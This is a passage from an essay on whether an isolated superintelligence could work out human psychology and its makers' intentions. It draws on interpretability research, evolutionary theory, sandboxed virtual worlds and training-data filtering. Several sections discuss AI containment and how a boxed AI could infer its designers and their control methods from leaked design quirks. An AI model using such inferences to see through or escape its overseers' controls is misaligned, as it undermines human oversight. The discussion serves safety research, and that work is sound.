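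Claude did better when Kundu included the vocabulary. In all six attempts, it identified which of two versions of a small language model had learned to agree with whatever the user suggested. It noticed that one version copied answer labels such as "B" much more strongly than the other.

A reader of weights can also see things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A statistical error produced apparent signs of social emotion. Méloux and colleagues warn that common methods for explaining neural networks can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks full of random numbers. Kundu checked for this with 10 untrained networks, and Claude correctly identified all of them as untrained.

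### How far anyone can explain a whole network

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with a leading language model, yet researchers still can't fully explain some networks that are much smaller than these. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes the nonprofit Alignment Research Center's collection of networks that do simple calculations. The largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and did not succeed. Llama 3.1 70B has about two billion times as many weights as the 32-weight network.

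Large companies have also found it hard to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team long had the same ambition, but it now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language, but the translations are not reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard.

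Some researchers are more hopeful. In the past, many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this confusion came from fixable flaws in older networks and weak tools for studying them, and that people can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, a superintelligence might read a large network quite easily. But the people who interpret these neurons already know what cats are, and a superintelligence that had only the network might not.

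### What a model can report about itself

A model might be able to notice what is going on inside it without reading its weights. An October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found some evidence of this. The researchers recorded the pattern of activity that went with a particular idea, such as text in capital letters. They then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the added idea about 20 percent of the time.

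That ability is real but unreliable, and it concerns what the model is processing at that moment, so it wouldn't let the model list everything its weights contain. Models also do a lot of computation that doesn't appear in what they write. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A language model can describe people without examining its own weights, just as most people can explain jealousy without knowing which of their neurons are involved. If asked, today's language models would say that their makers sleep, grieve and lie to one another, and could add what people tend to lie about. They can often name the company that built them, and sometimes its founders.

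### If the archive included the weights

Suppose the isolated AI got its intelligence from hand-designed algorithms, but its engineers carelessly left a language model's weights in the archive. If the archive also held the code for running the model, the AI could generate as much human-like text as it needed without interpreting the weights one by one.

At first the superintelligence couldn't understand a word of the model's output. But language models start out the same way and learn to use words sensibly from text alone, so a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well. Unlike a scholar with a few Linear A tablets, it could generate billions of sentences and test its guesses by changing a word and seeing how the model continued. The text would contain no more information about people than the weights do, but that could still be a great deal. The text would also contain the model's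 errors, and the superintelligence would have few ways to find them.

So a language model, or an AI that can run one, can largely answer the question that opened this subject. "Largely" is needed because people don't write everything down, and what they do write is sometimes wrong or flattering. But the knowledge comes from human beings who described themselves at enormous length, and it shows very little about what anyone could infer from code. The same 600 lines could train a model on DNA sequences or records of chess games instead, and its weights would then tell the AI about genes or openings and almost nothing about grief. (Developers could also try to remove the human material from ordinary text before training.)

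## Reasoning from the laws of physics to human minds

The isolated AI has no human writing to learn from, and its code may contain nothing about grief. In Bostrom's other route, the AI starts from physics and reasons forward, through planets, life and societies, to beings who write programs like it.

Each step determines only some of what follows. The laws of physics guarantee that a carbon atom can form up to four bonds, and life is likely to make use of that, but they don't determine whether its planet has one moon or two. The AI has a chance of predicting human psychology if it follows mostly from things that were certain or likely to happen, but if it follows mostly from accidents, the AI would have to learn about those accidents from its code.

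### What the AI can take for granted

The AI is running a program that somebody wrote, so it can rule out every possible world in which nobody writes it. It would therefore know that life arose, even if life is extremely rare. Suppose that the right laws of physics, suitable planets, life, natural selection, intelligent social animals, a technical civilisation and the decision to build this particular program each had one chance in ten, given the steps before it. All seven together would have one chance in 10 million. That low probability isn't a reason to dismiss the chain of reasoning, because the AI isn't forecasting whether programmers will appear.

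The same reasoning favours some kinds of maker over others. Suppose the AI compares two possible worlds, one where intelligent animals live in groups and one where they live alone. It thinks the solitary world ten times as probable. But the chance that anyone ever writes its code is one in 1,000 in the social world and one in a million in the solitary one. (I have made these figures up, and nobody knows the real ones.) The AI's existence is therefore 1,000 times as probable in the social world:

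new odds = 1/10 × 1,000 = 100 to 1 in favour of social makers

That is about ten bits of evidence about the makers' way of life, and the AI hasn't yet opened the file.

Philosophers disagree about how to calculate these odds. Some think that an observer should favour worlds that contain more observers like itself, a rule called the self-indication assumption. If solitary makers would run 1,000 copies of the program and social makers only one, the rule would cancel the factor of 1,000 and return the odds to 1 to 10. Other philosophers reject the rule, and the AI could not run any experiment to settle the dispute.

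The AI's makers could be machines, but then somebody must have made those machines. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky traces the knowledge of an imagined civilisation of superintelligences back in this way to the first intelligent beings, whose minds came from natural selection. So the AI can be fairly sure that evolution produced its makers or their makers.

### The links of the chain

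The table takes each link as given once the AI has accepted the ones above it.

| Link | Had to be so | Likely | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Memory can last, and there is energy to use | Space has three dimensions | The exact strength of gravity |
| Chemistry and planets | Carbon forms up to four bonds | Some rocky planets have liquid water | The length of the day |
| Life | Something copies itself | It consists of carbon compounds in water | The four letters of DNA |
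| Natural selection | Better copiers become more common | They compete for food and space | Which useful mutation comes first |
| Intelligent social animals | They learn from experience | They favour relatives and bluff rivals | They have two parents and drink milk |
| Technical civilisation | It can make precise tools | It has teaching and language | Its members have ten fingers |
| Builders of the program | Somebody or something produced the code | They wanted a machine that reasons | What they were like at home |

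The AI would already have serious trouble working out the laws of physics. In 1917 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest argued that planets couldn't keep stable orbits if space had more than three dimensions, so an AI might well guess that space has three. But physicists had to measure the strength of gravity and the mass of the electron, and nobody has derived either from anything simpler. Some such constants may have a deeper explanation, but the AI would have to find it. It couldn't try every possible set of laws, because each extra bit needed to specify them would double the work.

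If the AI somehow knew our laws of physics, which is a generous assumption, it could derive chemistry from them, though the calculation would be enormous. Nobody knows how easily life begins, because we know of only one example, but the AI doesn't need to answer that question. Many chance details of early biochemistry would also make little difference to psychology. For example, a species with six letters in its DNA instead of four could be just as prone to jealousy.

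Natural selection is the most dependable step in this reasoning because it follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Suppose one animal in 10,000 has a mutation that gives it 1 percent more offspring than the others. The ratio of mutants to non-mutants grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After 1,000 generations, it has grown by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and mutants outnumber the rest by about two to one. Chance can still wipe out a useful mutation while few animals carry it, but the general tendency would be the same on any planet where creatures inherit traits that affect how many offspring they leave.

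A superintelligence could quickly infer some of its makers' psychology. Animals that ignored injuries or never looked for food would leave few descendants, so its makers presumably have something that functions like pain and hunger, though knowing this is still far from knowing what they are like.

### Family, fighting and bluff

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives would spread. Hamilton's rule is:

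r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the relative gains. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of the gene. It is 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

Suppose an alarm call means the caller has 0.3 fewer offspring on average, because a hawk may notice it, but lets a nearby relative have one more. If the relative is a sibling, relatedness times benefit (r × b) is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so calling spreads. If the relative is a cousin, r × b is only 0.125, and calling dies out. With four cousins within earshot, each having one more offspring, the total would be 0.5 and calling would spread.

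Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Earth, so an AI could discover it and expect its makers to care about their families. But relatedness, r, depends on how a species reproduces. If the makers were clones, r would be 1, and a sibling's offspring would count for as much as their own. With two parents, a young animal does best by taking food from its brother until his loss is twice its gain. Its mother is equally related to both, so she would do best to stop it when his loss equals its gain. The AI could therefore predict that siblings would squabble and exasperate their parents in a species with two parents, and that both would happen much less among clones. It couldn't tell from the rule whether its makers had two parents or were clones.

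Game theory offers similar predictions about strangers. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a way of behaving that, once nearly everyone in a population has adopted it, no rare alternative can displace. In the best-known example, from the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, two animals want the same food. Let the food be worth 4 offspring and a serious injury cost 10. "Hawks" fight until one of them is hurt, while "doves" threaten but run away if attacked. Two hawks get (4 − 10)/2 = −3 each on average, a hawk takes all 4 from a dove, and two doves average 2 each. If a fraction h of the population are hawks:

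hawk's average = −3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 7h

dove's average = 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h

Hawks and doves do equally well when h, the share of hawks, is 0.4. If there are more hawks than that, doves do better, and if there are fewer, hawks do better, so the population settles at 40 percent hawks. A species with dangerous weapons should therefore show a good deal of restraint and sometimes make threats it doesn't mean to carry out. This prediction would help an AI that has to judge whether its makers deceive one another.

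Another stable strategy is to fight for what you already hold and give way to anyone who holds something first, which looks rather like the beginning of property. But in the simple version of the game, it is just as stable for the newcomer always to win and the owner to leave. A Mexican spider seems to behave this way, moving out when another spider runs into its hiding place. Since the mathematics allows both customs, an AI would need other evidence to know which one its makers had.

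The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) that principles of this kind should apply to life on other planets. Kershenbaum expects alien animals to move, compete, cooperate and communicate for much the same reasons as animals on Earth, and any species with advanced technology to be social and have a language. That seems reasonable, but human minds are only one of a very large number of possible kinds of mind that fit this description.

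### Does evolution keep finding the same answers?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris goes further and thinks that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes him and gives many examples of convergence, the independent evolution of similar features. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in different groups of mammals. Unrelated plants on poor, waterlogged soil have developed pitchers that trap insects. Whole communities of lizards have evolved along similar lines on different Caribbean islands.

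If only a few designs work well, an AI could calculate what they are and expect its makers to have one of them. An eye with a lens is a good candidate for such a design, since octopuses and vertebrates evolved theirs separately. Intelligence is also a reasonable candidate, because crows, apes and octopuses all solve problems cleverly and their last common ancestor almost certainly didn't.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould took the opposite view. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and playing it again, and doubted that anything like humans would appear even in a million replays. Small early events would send evolution in another direction, and later events would add to the difference.

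Blount and colleagues point out that a list of convergent features doesn't settle the matter, because biologists rarely know how many other species faced the same conditions and failed to evolve the feature. It is also easy to list one-offs. Blount and colleagues' list includes elephants, chameleons, the platypus and hominins, the group that humans belong to. Woodpeckers and a lemur called the aye-aye both get grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and tongue while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

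Conway Morris has suggested that life on an Earth-like planet would look much like life here. Blount and colleagues reply that life in New Zealand doesn't look much like life on the rest of the Earth. Its only native land mammals were bats, and its animals included flightless parrots, giant eagles and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground.

One fairly clear trend is that closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do. Close relatives start with similar genes and similar ways of growing a body, so the same mutations are available to them. This trend makes alien minds harder to predict. An octopus is a very distant relative of ours, but a species from another planet would share no ancestors with us at all. An AI reasoning from physics has to choose between species that are at least that different from one another.

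### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists now rerun evolution on a small scale, though Gould thought nobody could rerun it. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. They live in flasks with a small daily ration of glucose, and Lenski's team regularly freezes samples, so it can revive earlier generations and let them evolve again.

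Much of what happened was repeatable. According to Blount and colleagues, all twelve populations grew faster than their ancestor and developed larger cells. Many of the useful mutations affected the same genes in several populations, though the mutations were rarely identical. When researchers moved bacteria from each population to a different sugar after 2,000 generations, some did much better than others at first, but after another 1,000 generations they did nearly equally well. An AI that understood the flasks could probably have predicted much of this.

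It would have had more trouble with citrate. The liquid in the flasks contains plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population developed the ability and grew to several times its former size. The other eleven still hadn't after 65,000 generations.

To find out whether this was pure luck, the researchers revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in the successful population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability to feed on citrate again, which suggests that some earlier mutation had made it possible. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability took so long to evolve. As Blount and colleagues describe the results, feeding on citrate would have helped the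 original bacteria slightly, but mutations that improved their use of glucose helped much more and outcompeted it. For a time, those mutations even made the ability harmful. It could spread only after the period of large improvements had ended.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the experiment supports Gould. When their group gave another strain of *E. coli* nothing but citrate to live on, the ability appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's strain is missing five letters from a gene, so it can't recover a useful substance that it expels while taking in citrate. Minnich and Hovde estimate that this strain needed two mutations, with chances of about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, or 1 in 10^14 together. About 10^14 cells had lived by the time it gained the ability. They argue that all twelve flasks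 would probably have changed quickly with the other strain.

This correction is useful because it shows that an outcome that looks like a freak event can be almost routine under other conditions. It doesn't fully explain the replays, in which the later bacteria succeeded and the earlier ones never did. If Minnich and Hovde are right, the result still depended on accidents, namely five missing letters in the ancestor's DNA and how often someone changed the liquid. An AI that knew all the laws of biology, but not which strain was in the flask, would still have made the wrong prediction.

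Part of the disagreement is about the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) notes that it can mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one and is quite likely once the earlier one has happened. Its full title reports both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in the same bacteria. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026), which covers 10,000 generations, similarly describes the overall gain in fitness as predictable but the exact mutations and their order as usually unpredictable.

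In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with E. coli, all twelve populations evolved larger cells, but only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The AI would have to work out whether human psychology is a repeatable outcome, like the larger cells, or a rare one, like the use of citrate. Some of it, such as fear of injury, is probably repeatable. But the brain that could eventually write a program appeared in one lineage after some four billion years, which looks more like the use of citrate.

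### Limits that any animal faces

Some features of the mind may follow from a thinker's limits, whatever its ancestors were. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) derives several such features from three human limits: people have little time to learn, each person has only one brain with a fixed capacity, and people can't copy the contents of one brain into another.

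Limited time means that people have to learn from few examples. Anyone who needed to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would not have lasted long. It also gives the young a reason to explore. Suppose your favourite restaurant is worth 7 points, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 9. On your last evening in town, the new one is a bad bet, because its average is 6.5. But with ten evenings left, you can try it once and keep going back if it is good:

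new restaurant first = 1/2 × (10 × 9) + 1/2 × (4 + 9 × 7) = 78.5

favourite every time = 10 × 7 = 70

So an AI that had never met a child could work out that creatures with most of their lives ahead of them should be more curious than old ones.

Limited computation favours breaking a problem into parts. A Rubik's cube never needs more than 20 moves, but finding the shortest solution takes a huge amount of calculation. The fastest human solvers instead learn standard sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and they use around 50 moves. Limited communication makes teaching and language worthwhile, and gives people a reason to build institutions that keep knowledge after its discoverers die.

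Griffiths says that the same limits apply to other animals. Crows have short lives, small brains and no way to copy their memories, but they haven't developed science, so the limits alone don't produce human intelligence. But the AI also knows that somebody wrote a long program. If its makers were animals with short lives and one brain each, they could hardly have done that without passing knowledge from one generation to the next. Together, the limits and the program make language and teaching much more probable than either does alone. I think this is the most persuasive conclusion about human psychology that the AI could draw from general principles.

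Sometimes the method even produces a human mistake. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk published on the website Edge, explains why people think too much about shark attacks and plane crashes. To decide whether to swim, a person imagines a few possible outcomes and judges how good or bad they are. If each outcome came to mind as often as it really happens, a rare disaster would nearly always be missing from such a small sample. For a quick and steady estimate, it is better to imagine each outcome in proportion to:

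probability × size of the gain or loss

Suppose that 999 swims in 1,000 are pleasant and gain 1 point each, and one ends in a shark attack that loses 1,000 points. Multiplying each outcome's probability by the size of its gain or loss gives 0.999 for a pleasant swim and 1 for an attack, so the swimmer should think about the shark about half the time. A swimmer who then judges the risk of an attack by how easily it comes to mind will greatly overestimate it.

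Psychologists had observed the bias decades before Griffiths explained it, so he knew what the answer should be, whereas the isolated AI wouldn't. In the same talk, Griffiths describes a person who has to make choices about a 20-year career but can plan only five years ahead. In that case, overestimating the chance of good events leads to better choices. An AI could derive both biases and still not know how often its makers faced each situation, or which other shortcuts their brains allowed.

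A lack of computing power also doesn't explain every human weakness. At the talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar and fat even after learning that it harms them. Griffiths agreed that limited resources don't explain all such behaviour. The usual explanation is that our tastes evolved when sugar and fat were scarce in our ancestors' diet.

Of sleep, lying and grief, lying is the easiest for an AI to predict, since animals with different interests can often gain by misleading one another. Sleep is much harder. People knew that animals sleep long before anyone had a theory of it, and biologists still disagree about why it is necessary. An AI that had never heard of sleep might predict that its makers rest, but it would have little reason to expect them to lose consciousness for a third of their lives.

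Grief is partly predictable. If the makers' children are helpless, parents who become distressed and search for a missing child will probably leave more descendants than parents who don't. An AI might therefore expect distress at separation. But searching is useless once a child is dead, and it isn't obvious why the distress should last for years. One theory is that lasting grief is a side effect of strong attachments. The AI could think of that theory, but it could also imagine a species whose members stop caring as soon as they see the body.

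### Many makers, one program

After reasoning from the laws of physics to the species that could exist, the AI still has to work out which of them built it. Clones, intelligent octopuses and a committee of machines could all have written the same code, since routines like sorting a list are much the same whoever writes them.

The AI's existence tells it mainly about traits that help with programming, such as planning ahead and following rules exactly. Even those may not be typical of the species. Suppose that 10 percent of a population is unusually patient, and that patient individuals are 20 times as likely as the others to become programmers. The share of programmers who are patient is then:

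(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 69%

If an AI correctly worked out that its programmers were patient and assumed that everyone else was too, it would be wrong about most people.

Bostrom's chain of reasoning goes one step further, to the methods the makers would use to control an AI. The AI has a little extra evidence for this step, because it can see that it has been given only its own code. Its makers might have withheld other input out of caution or for an experiment, or they might have forgotten to connect it.

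### What the makers want

Suppose the AI overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly what its makers would do in every situation. It might still not know what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function, R, which gives every action in every situation a score for how much the person wants it. The other is a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. If π is the complete behaviour, then:

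p(R) = π

The AI knows π and has to find p and R. But many pairs give the same π, much as many pairs of numbers add up to 10. Imagine a programmer who stays late to fix a bug. All of these accounts fit everything the programmer does:

| What the programmer wants | How the programmer chooses |
|---|---|
| To fix the bug | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores wants |
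| To do exactly what they are doing at each moment | By taking the most wanted action |
| To avoid exactly what they are doing at each moment | By taking the least wanted action |
| To keep the bug | By planning as if they wanted the opposite |

More observation can't help, because the accounts agree about every action the programmer would ever take. The usual way out is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work either. Take any pair that fits, including the sensible one. A short program can run the planner on the reward function to get π. Another short program can turn π into one of the silly pairs in the middle three rows, for instance by giving a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. So if K is the length of the shortest description and k is a small constant:

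K(silly pair) ≤ K(sensible pair) + k

The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any account can be. The sensible pair is probably more complicated, since it has to include the size of each human bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would need to separate how much they actually value the chocolate from the effect of the digits. The pair in the last row of the table is no easier to rule out, because it is the sensible pair with two minus signs added.

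Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this depends on the language of the descriptions, as Kolmogorov complexity always does. They also give arguments, but no proof, for their conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated.

The difficulty affects even modest conclusions an AI could draw from its archive. If a programmer changes a line and the program stops crashing, the AI can infer that the crash was a mistake only by assuming that the programmer wanted a working program and got better at producing one. Somebody who wanted crashes but was bad at causing them could have made the same change.

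Griffiths offers what amounts to a reply. A superintelligence that watched people fail to cure cancer shouldn't conclude that they don't mind having it. It should ask what a creature with limited time and brainpower would do if it wanted a cure, and see whether people behave like that. In general, it should assume that people choose methods that do well on:

expected benefit − cost of thinking

This rules out the programmer who plans backwards, and it treats many mistakes as sensible ways to save effort. It also fits the rest of the chain of reasoning, because evolution would tend to favour brains that don't waste effort.

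The reply is good, but it works by adding the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Evolution can't supply that assumption by itself, because evolution acts on what animals do, and every row of the table leads to the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider this approach, and object that it would be extremely difficult in practice and that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. People who use contraception are an example.

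An AI that could examine its makers' brains might do better, because a brain that represents a goal and works towards it could look different inside from one that follows a fixed routine. The isolated AI can't examine their brains, and it has only one file they wrote rather than a complete record of their behaviour.

People still routinely work out what others want. When a toddler brings a shoe to the front door and screams, most parents have a fair idea of what the child wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and mistakes, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. The isolated AI would have those assumptions only if its engineers had built them in, perhaps without noticing.

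## What keeping an AI ignorant of people can achieve

Engineers who want a superintelligence to know nothing about people have to check everything they put into it, including assumptions they may build in without noticing. They also have to decide how much usefulness to give up, since most work worth doing involves people in some way.

### A sealed virtual world

The philosopher David Chalmers introduced an ambitious version of this safeguard in a 2009 talk and examined it in 2010. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to an AI far beyond human ability, and also the safest, because it could take place in a virtual world that people create and monitor. "Singularity" here means a rapid rise to superintelligence, and in a leakproof one nothing could get out of the virtual world into ours.

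Chalmers points out that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless because it could have no effect on us. Even watching it lets some information out, so its designers also have to control what gets in. Nobody should talk to the AI or give it human texts, from which a superintelligence could easily work out much of our psychology. Even then, Chalmers writes, "some inferences from design will be possible", because people designed the world it lives in. Designers should keep that world's quirks to a minimum, along with any hint that it has designers.

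If a virtual world is a square with sides exactly 1,000,000 units long, that suggests its makers count in tens, as round numbers in source code do. If the designers let a random-number generator pick the length instead, the AI learns nothing from it about how they count, because makers with eight fingers would have been just as likely to get the same number. But the designers still have to choose the generator's range and decide whether the world has weather or other creatures. Building a world takes many such choices, and each can reveal a little about its makers.

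Chalmers expects a superintelligence to find quirks that its designers missed. In a footnote he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among the AIs, who would search their world for signs of their creators' weaknesses. He concludes that the leakproof ideal is unattainable for a superintelligence but still useful for earlier systems, because it should let people observe them safely for at least an initial period.

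In one of Chalmers's designs, programmers give the virtual world a simple physics and run the AIs' minds as separate programs outside it, much as video games do. The AIs could then examine their whole world without finding their own brains, and he thinks they would probably conclude that mind and matter are different kinds of thing. He would give them access to their own code only after people had studied them and decided that they were likely to be helpful. The engineers in the thought experiment instead seal the AI off and give it the code straight away.

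Heylighen's objection that intelligence needs a body and a surrounding world makes the design harder. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, that if bodies and culture are essential, designers can simply build them in. This answers Heylighen, but the only bodies and cultures the designers know well are those on Earth, so the AI would probably learn a good deal about us from whatever they built in.

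### Simulated people who think they are real

Jacob Cannell made a related proposal on LessWrong in 2010. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* describes a community of human-like AIs growing up in a simulated world. They would believe they were human, and this belief would be rational given their evidence. Information would enter their world only once, when people built it. Cannell also suggested altering the world's history so that computers there were weaker and AI seemed a long way off, but warned that altering it too much would make the inhabitants less useful for developing real technology.

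One commenter asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could play an equivalent trick on a brilliant adult. A more technical objection was that a world would have to grow from very simple rules to look undesigned, and running it from the beginning until a civilisation appeared would take far too much computing. If the programmers took shortcuts, the inhabitants could find traces of those shortcuts.

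Cannell replied that the laws of physics are such a simple starting point, and that the simulation could begin only a few generations back. Cannell added that we can't tell whether we are in a simulation ourselves. The commenter claimed to be confident only that they weren't living in a simulation run by anyone less intelligent, and then conceded that even this assumed computing power was scarce for the simulators.

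Starting a few generations back doesn't really answer the objection. A world that starts partway through its history needs a past, including old letters and memories of grandparents, which somebody has to invent or copy from ours. There is also an ethical problem, as another commenter accused Cannell of wanting to put "an entire civilization into a jar" for economic gain, and Cannell admitted that the moral implications were complex.

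Cannell's proposal doesn't keep an AI ignorant of people. The AIs would know human psychology because their own minds would be humanlike, and they would be unaware only that somebody had made them. An AI that began to suspect this would probably guess first, correctly, that its makers were like itself.

### How much one page gives away

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess a text one letter at a time. From their guesses, Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At one bit per character, a page of 2,000 characters carries about 2,000 bits, although a computer normally uses 16,000 to store it. Researchers now use language models instead of human guessers. In plain English text, where each character takes up one byte, the formula in *A Language Model from 1913* amounts to:

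bits per character = −ln(probability the model gives the text) / (ln 2 × number of characters)

Most of those 2,000 bits concern the page's topic and choice of words. If a tenth of them are evidence about human nature, the page holds 200 bits of such evidence. The earlier guess for a one-megabyte program was 80 bits of evidence about its makers' psychology. Both figures are invented, but on these assumptions the page holds two and a half times as much relevant evidence as the program, in one five-hundredth of the length.

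The page can also deal with subjects that don't affect code. A reader who understands the 43-character sentence "She still laid a place for him at the table" learns more about grief than they could from a million lines of sorting routines.

A person could type an accurate 400-character paragraph about an AI's makers in about two minutes, but an AI without that paragraph couldn't make up for it by computing. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, there are roughly 2^400 plausible English paragraphs of that length, about twice as many as Lloyd's universe-sized computer could have tried since the big bang. Even if the computer had produced half of them, it couldn't tell which ones described its makers accurately.

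All this assumes a reader who knows English, as Shannon's guessers did. The isolated AI would see the first page as a string of unfamiliar marks, and it might need a great many pages, or some pictures, before it could read any. Once it had a language, it would learn faster from conversation. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, but the AI can choose the question, whereas a file contains only what its authors happened to leave there. At ten seconds each, a person could answer 100 questions about human beings in about 17 minutes.

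### Removing a subject from the training data

A trained language model's weights already hold a great deal about people, so its developers can't keep it ignorant of them by isolating it. They can try to remove a subject from the training data before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with areas of biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. They used another language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage.

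The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, but the filtering remained effective through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that suppress knowledge a model already has usually fail within a few hundred steps.

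However, the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. When a model received the relevant summary along with the question, it did well whether or not its training data had been filtered. The filter had removed facts, but not the ability to reason with them. A superintelligence that knew nothing about people could presumably reason about them too, once somebody gave it a page of information.

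Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Filtering whole documents can miss short passages that a model can learn from. GPT-2 was trained on English documents, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

The largest models had 1.8 billion weights. After the removal, they predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, giving models that matched an ordinary one trained with about one 30th of the computing. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and one generated text describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

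Removing a subject from the training data still left a detectable gap. Rathi and Radford could use the filtered models' internal activity to tell medical words from other words almost as well as they could with an unfiltered model, but they had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Their explanation is that a model can separate what it has been trained on from what it hasn't, without understanding the rest. An AI with a library about bridges and medicines, but nothing about the people who use them, might likewise notice that something was missing. Bostrom made a similar point about what a peptide database leaves out.

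### Facts that nobody wrote down

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave plenty of evidence for it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave GPT-3.5 further training on thousands of statements about places with names like "City 50337". One statement might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. None identified the city, which was Paris, or mentioned a known city within 2,000 kilometres of it. When the researchers asked for the real name, the models answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average across five hidden cities, without writing out any reasoning.

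In another test, a model saw the results of single coin flips and had to learn how biased the coin was. Each flip provides only about 0.04 bits of evidence for distinguishing a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that lands heads 70 percent, so no single flip would have looked worth removing. Reaching 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers compared how likely the trained models considered a bias of 80 percent, and from this they could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all 8 with GPT-4.

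The same method often failed on harder problems, such as an unlabelled mixture of two mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and today's models are far more capable than either.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) later reported that models trained to reason in writing before answering could combine separate facts from their training into conclusions that no document stated. On syllogisms, they did about as well as a model with all the training documents in its context. But the extra reasoning helped little when no chain of learned facts led to the answer, which suggests a limit to what models can infer from their training.

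The City 50337 experiment also depended on what GPT-3.5 had already learned. Distances can identify a point on the globe, but the name "Paris" and the ability to say what people eat there came from earlier training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names generally behaved as if it lived in that century. The bird names could have this effect only because the model's earlier training had covered the period. An isolated AI might be just as good at collecting faint traces of its makers from its code, but it would have no knowledge of people to connect them to.

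### Testing for ignorance

Engineers who had tried to keep an AI ignorant of people would want to check that they had succeeded, but a simple quiz could overstate or understate what the AI knew. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 percent on a standard biology test, against 25 percent for random guessing, so they had to remove the questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology.

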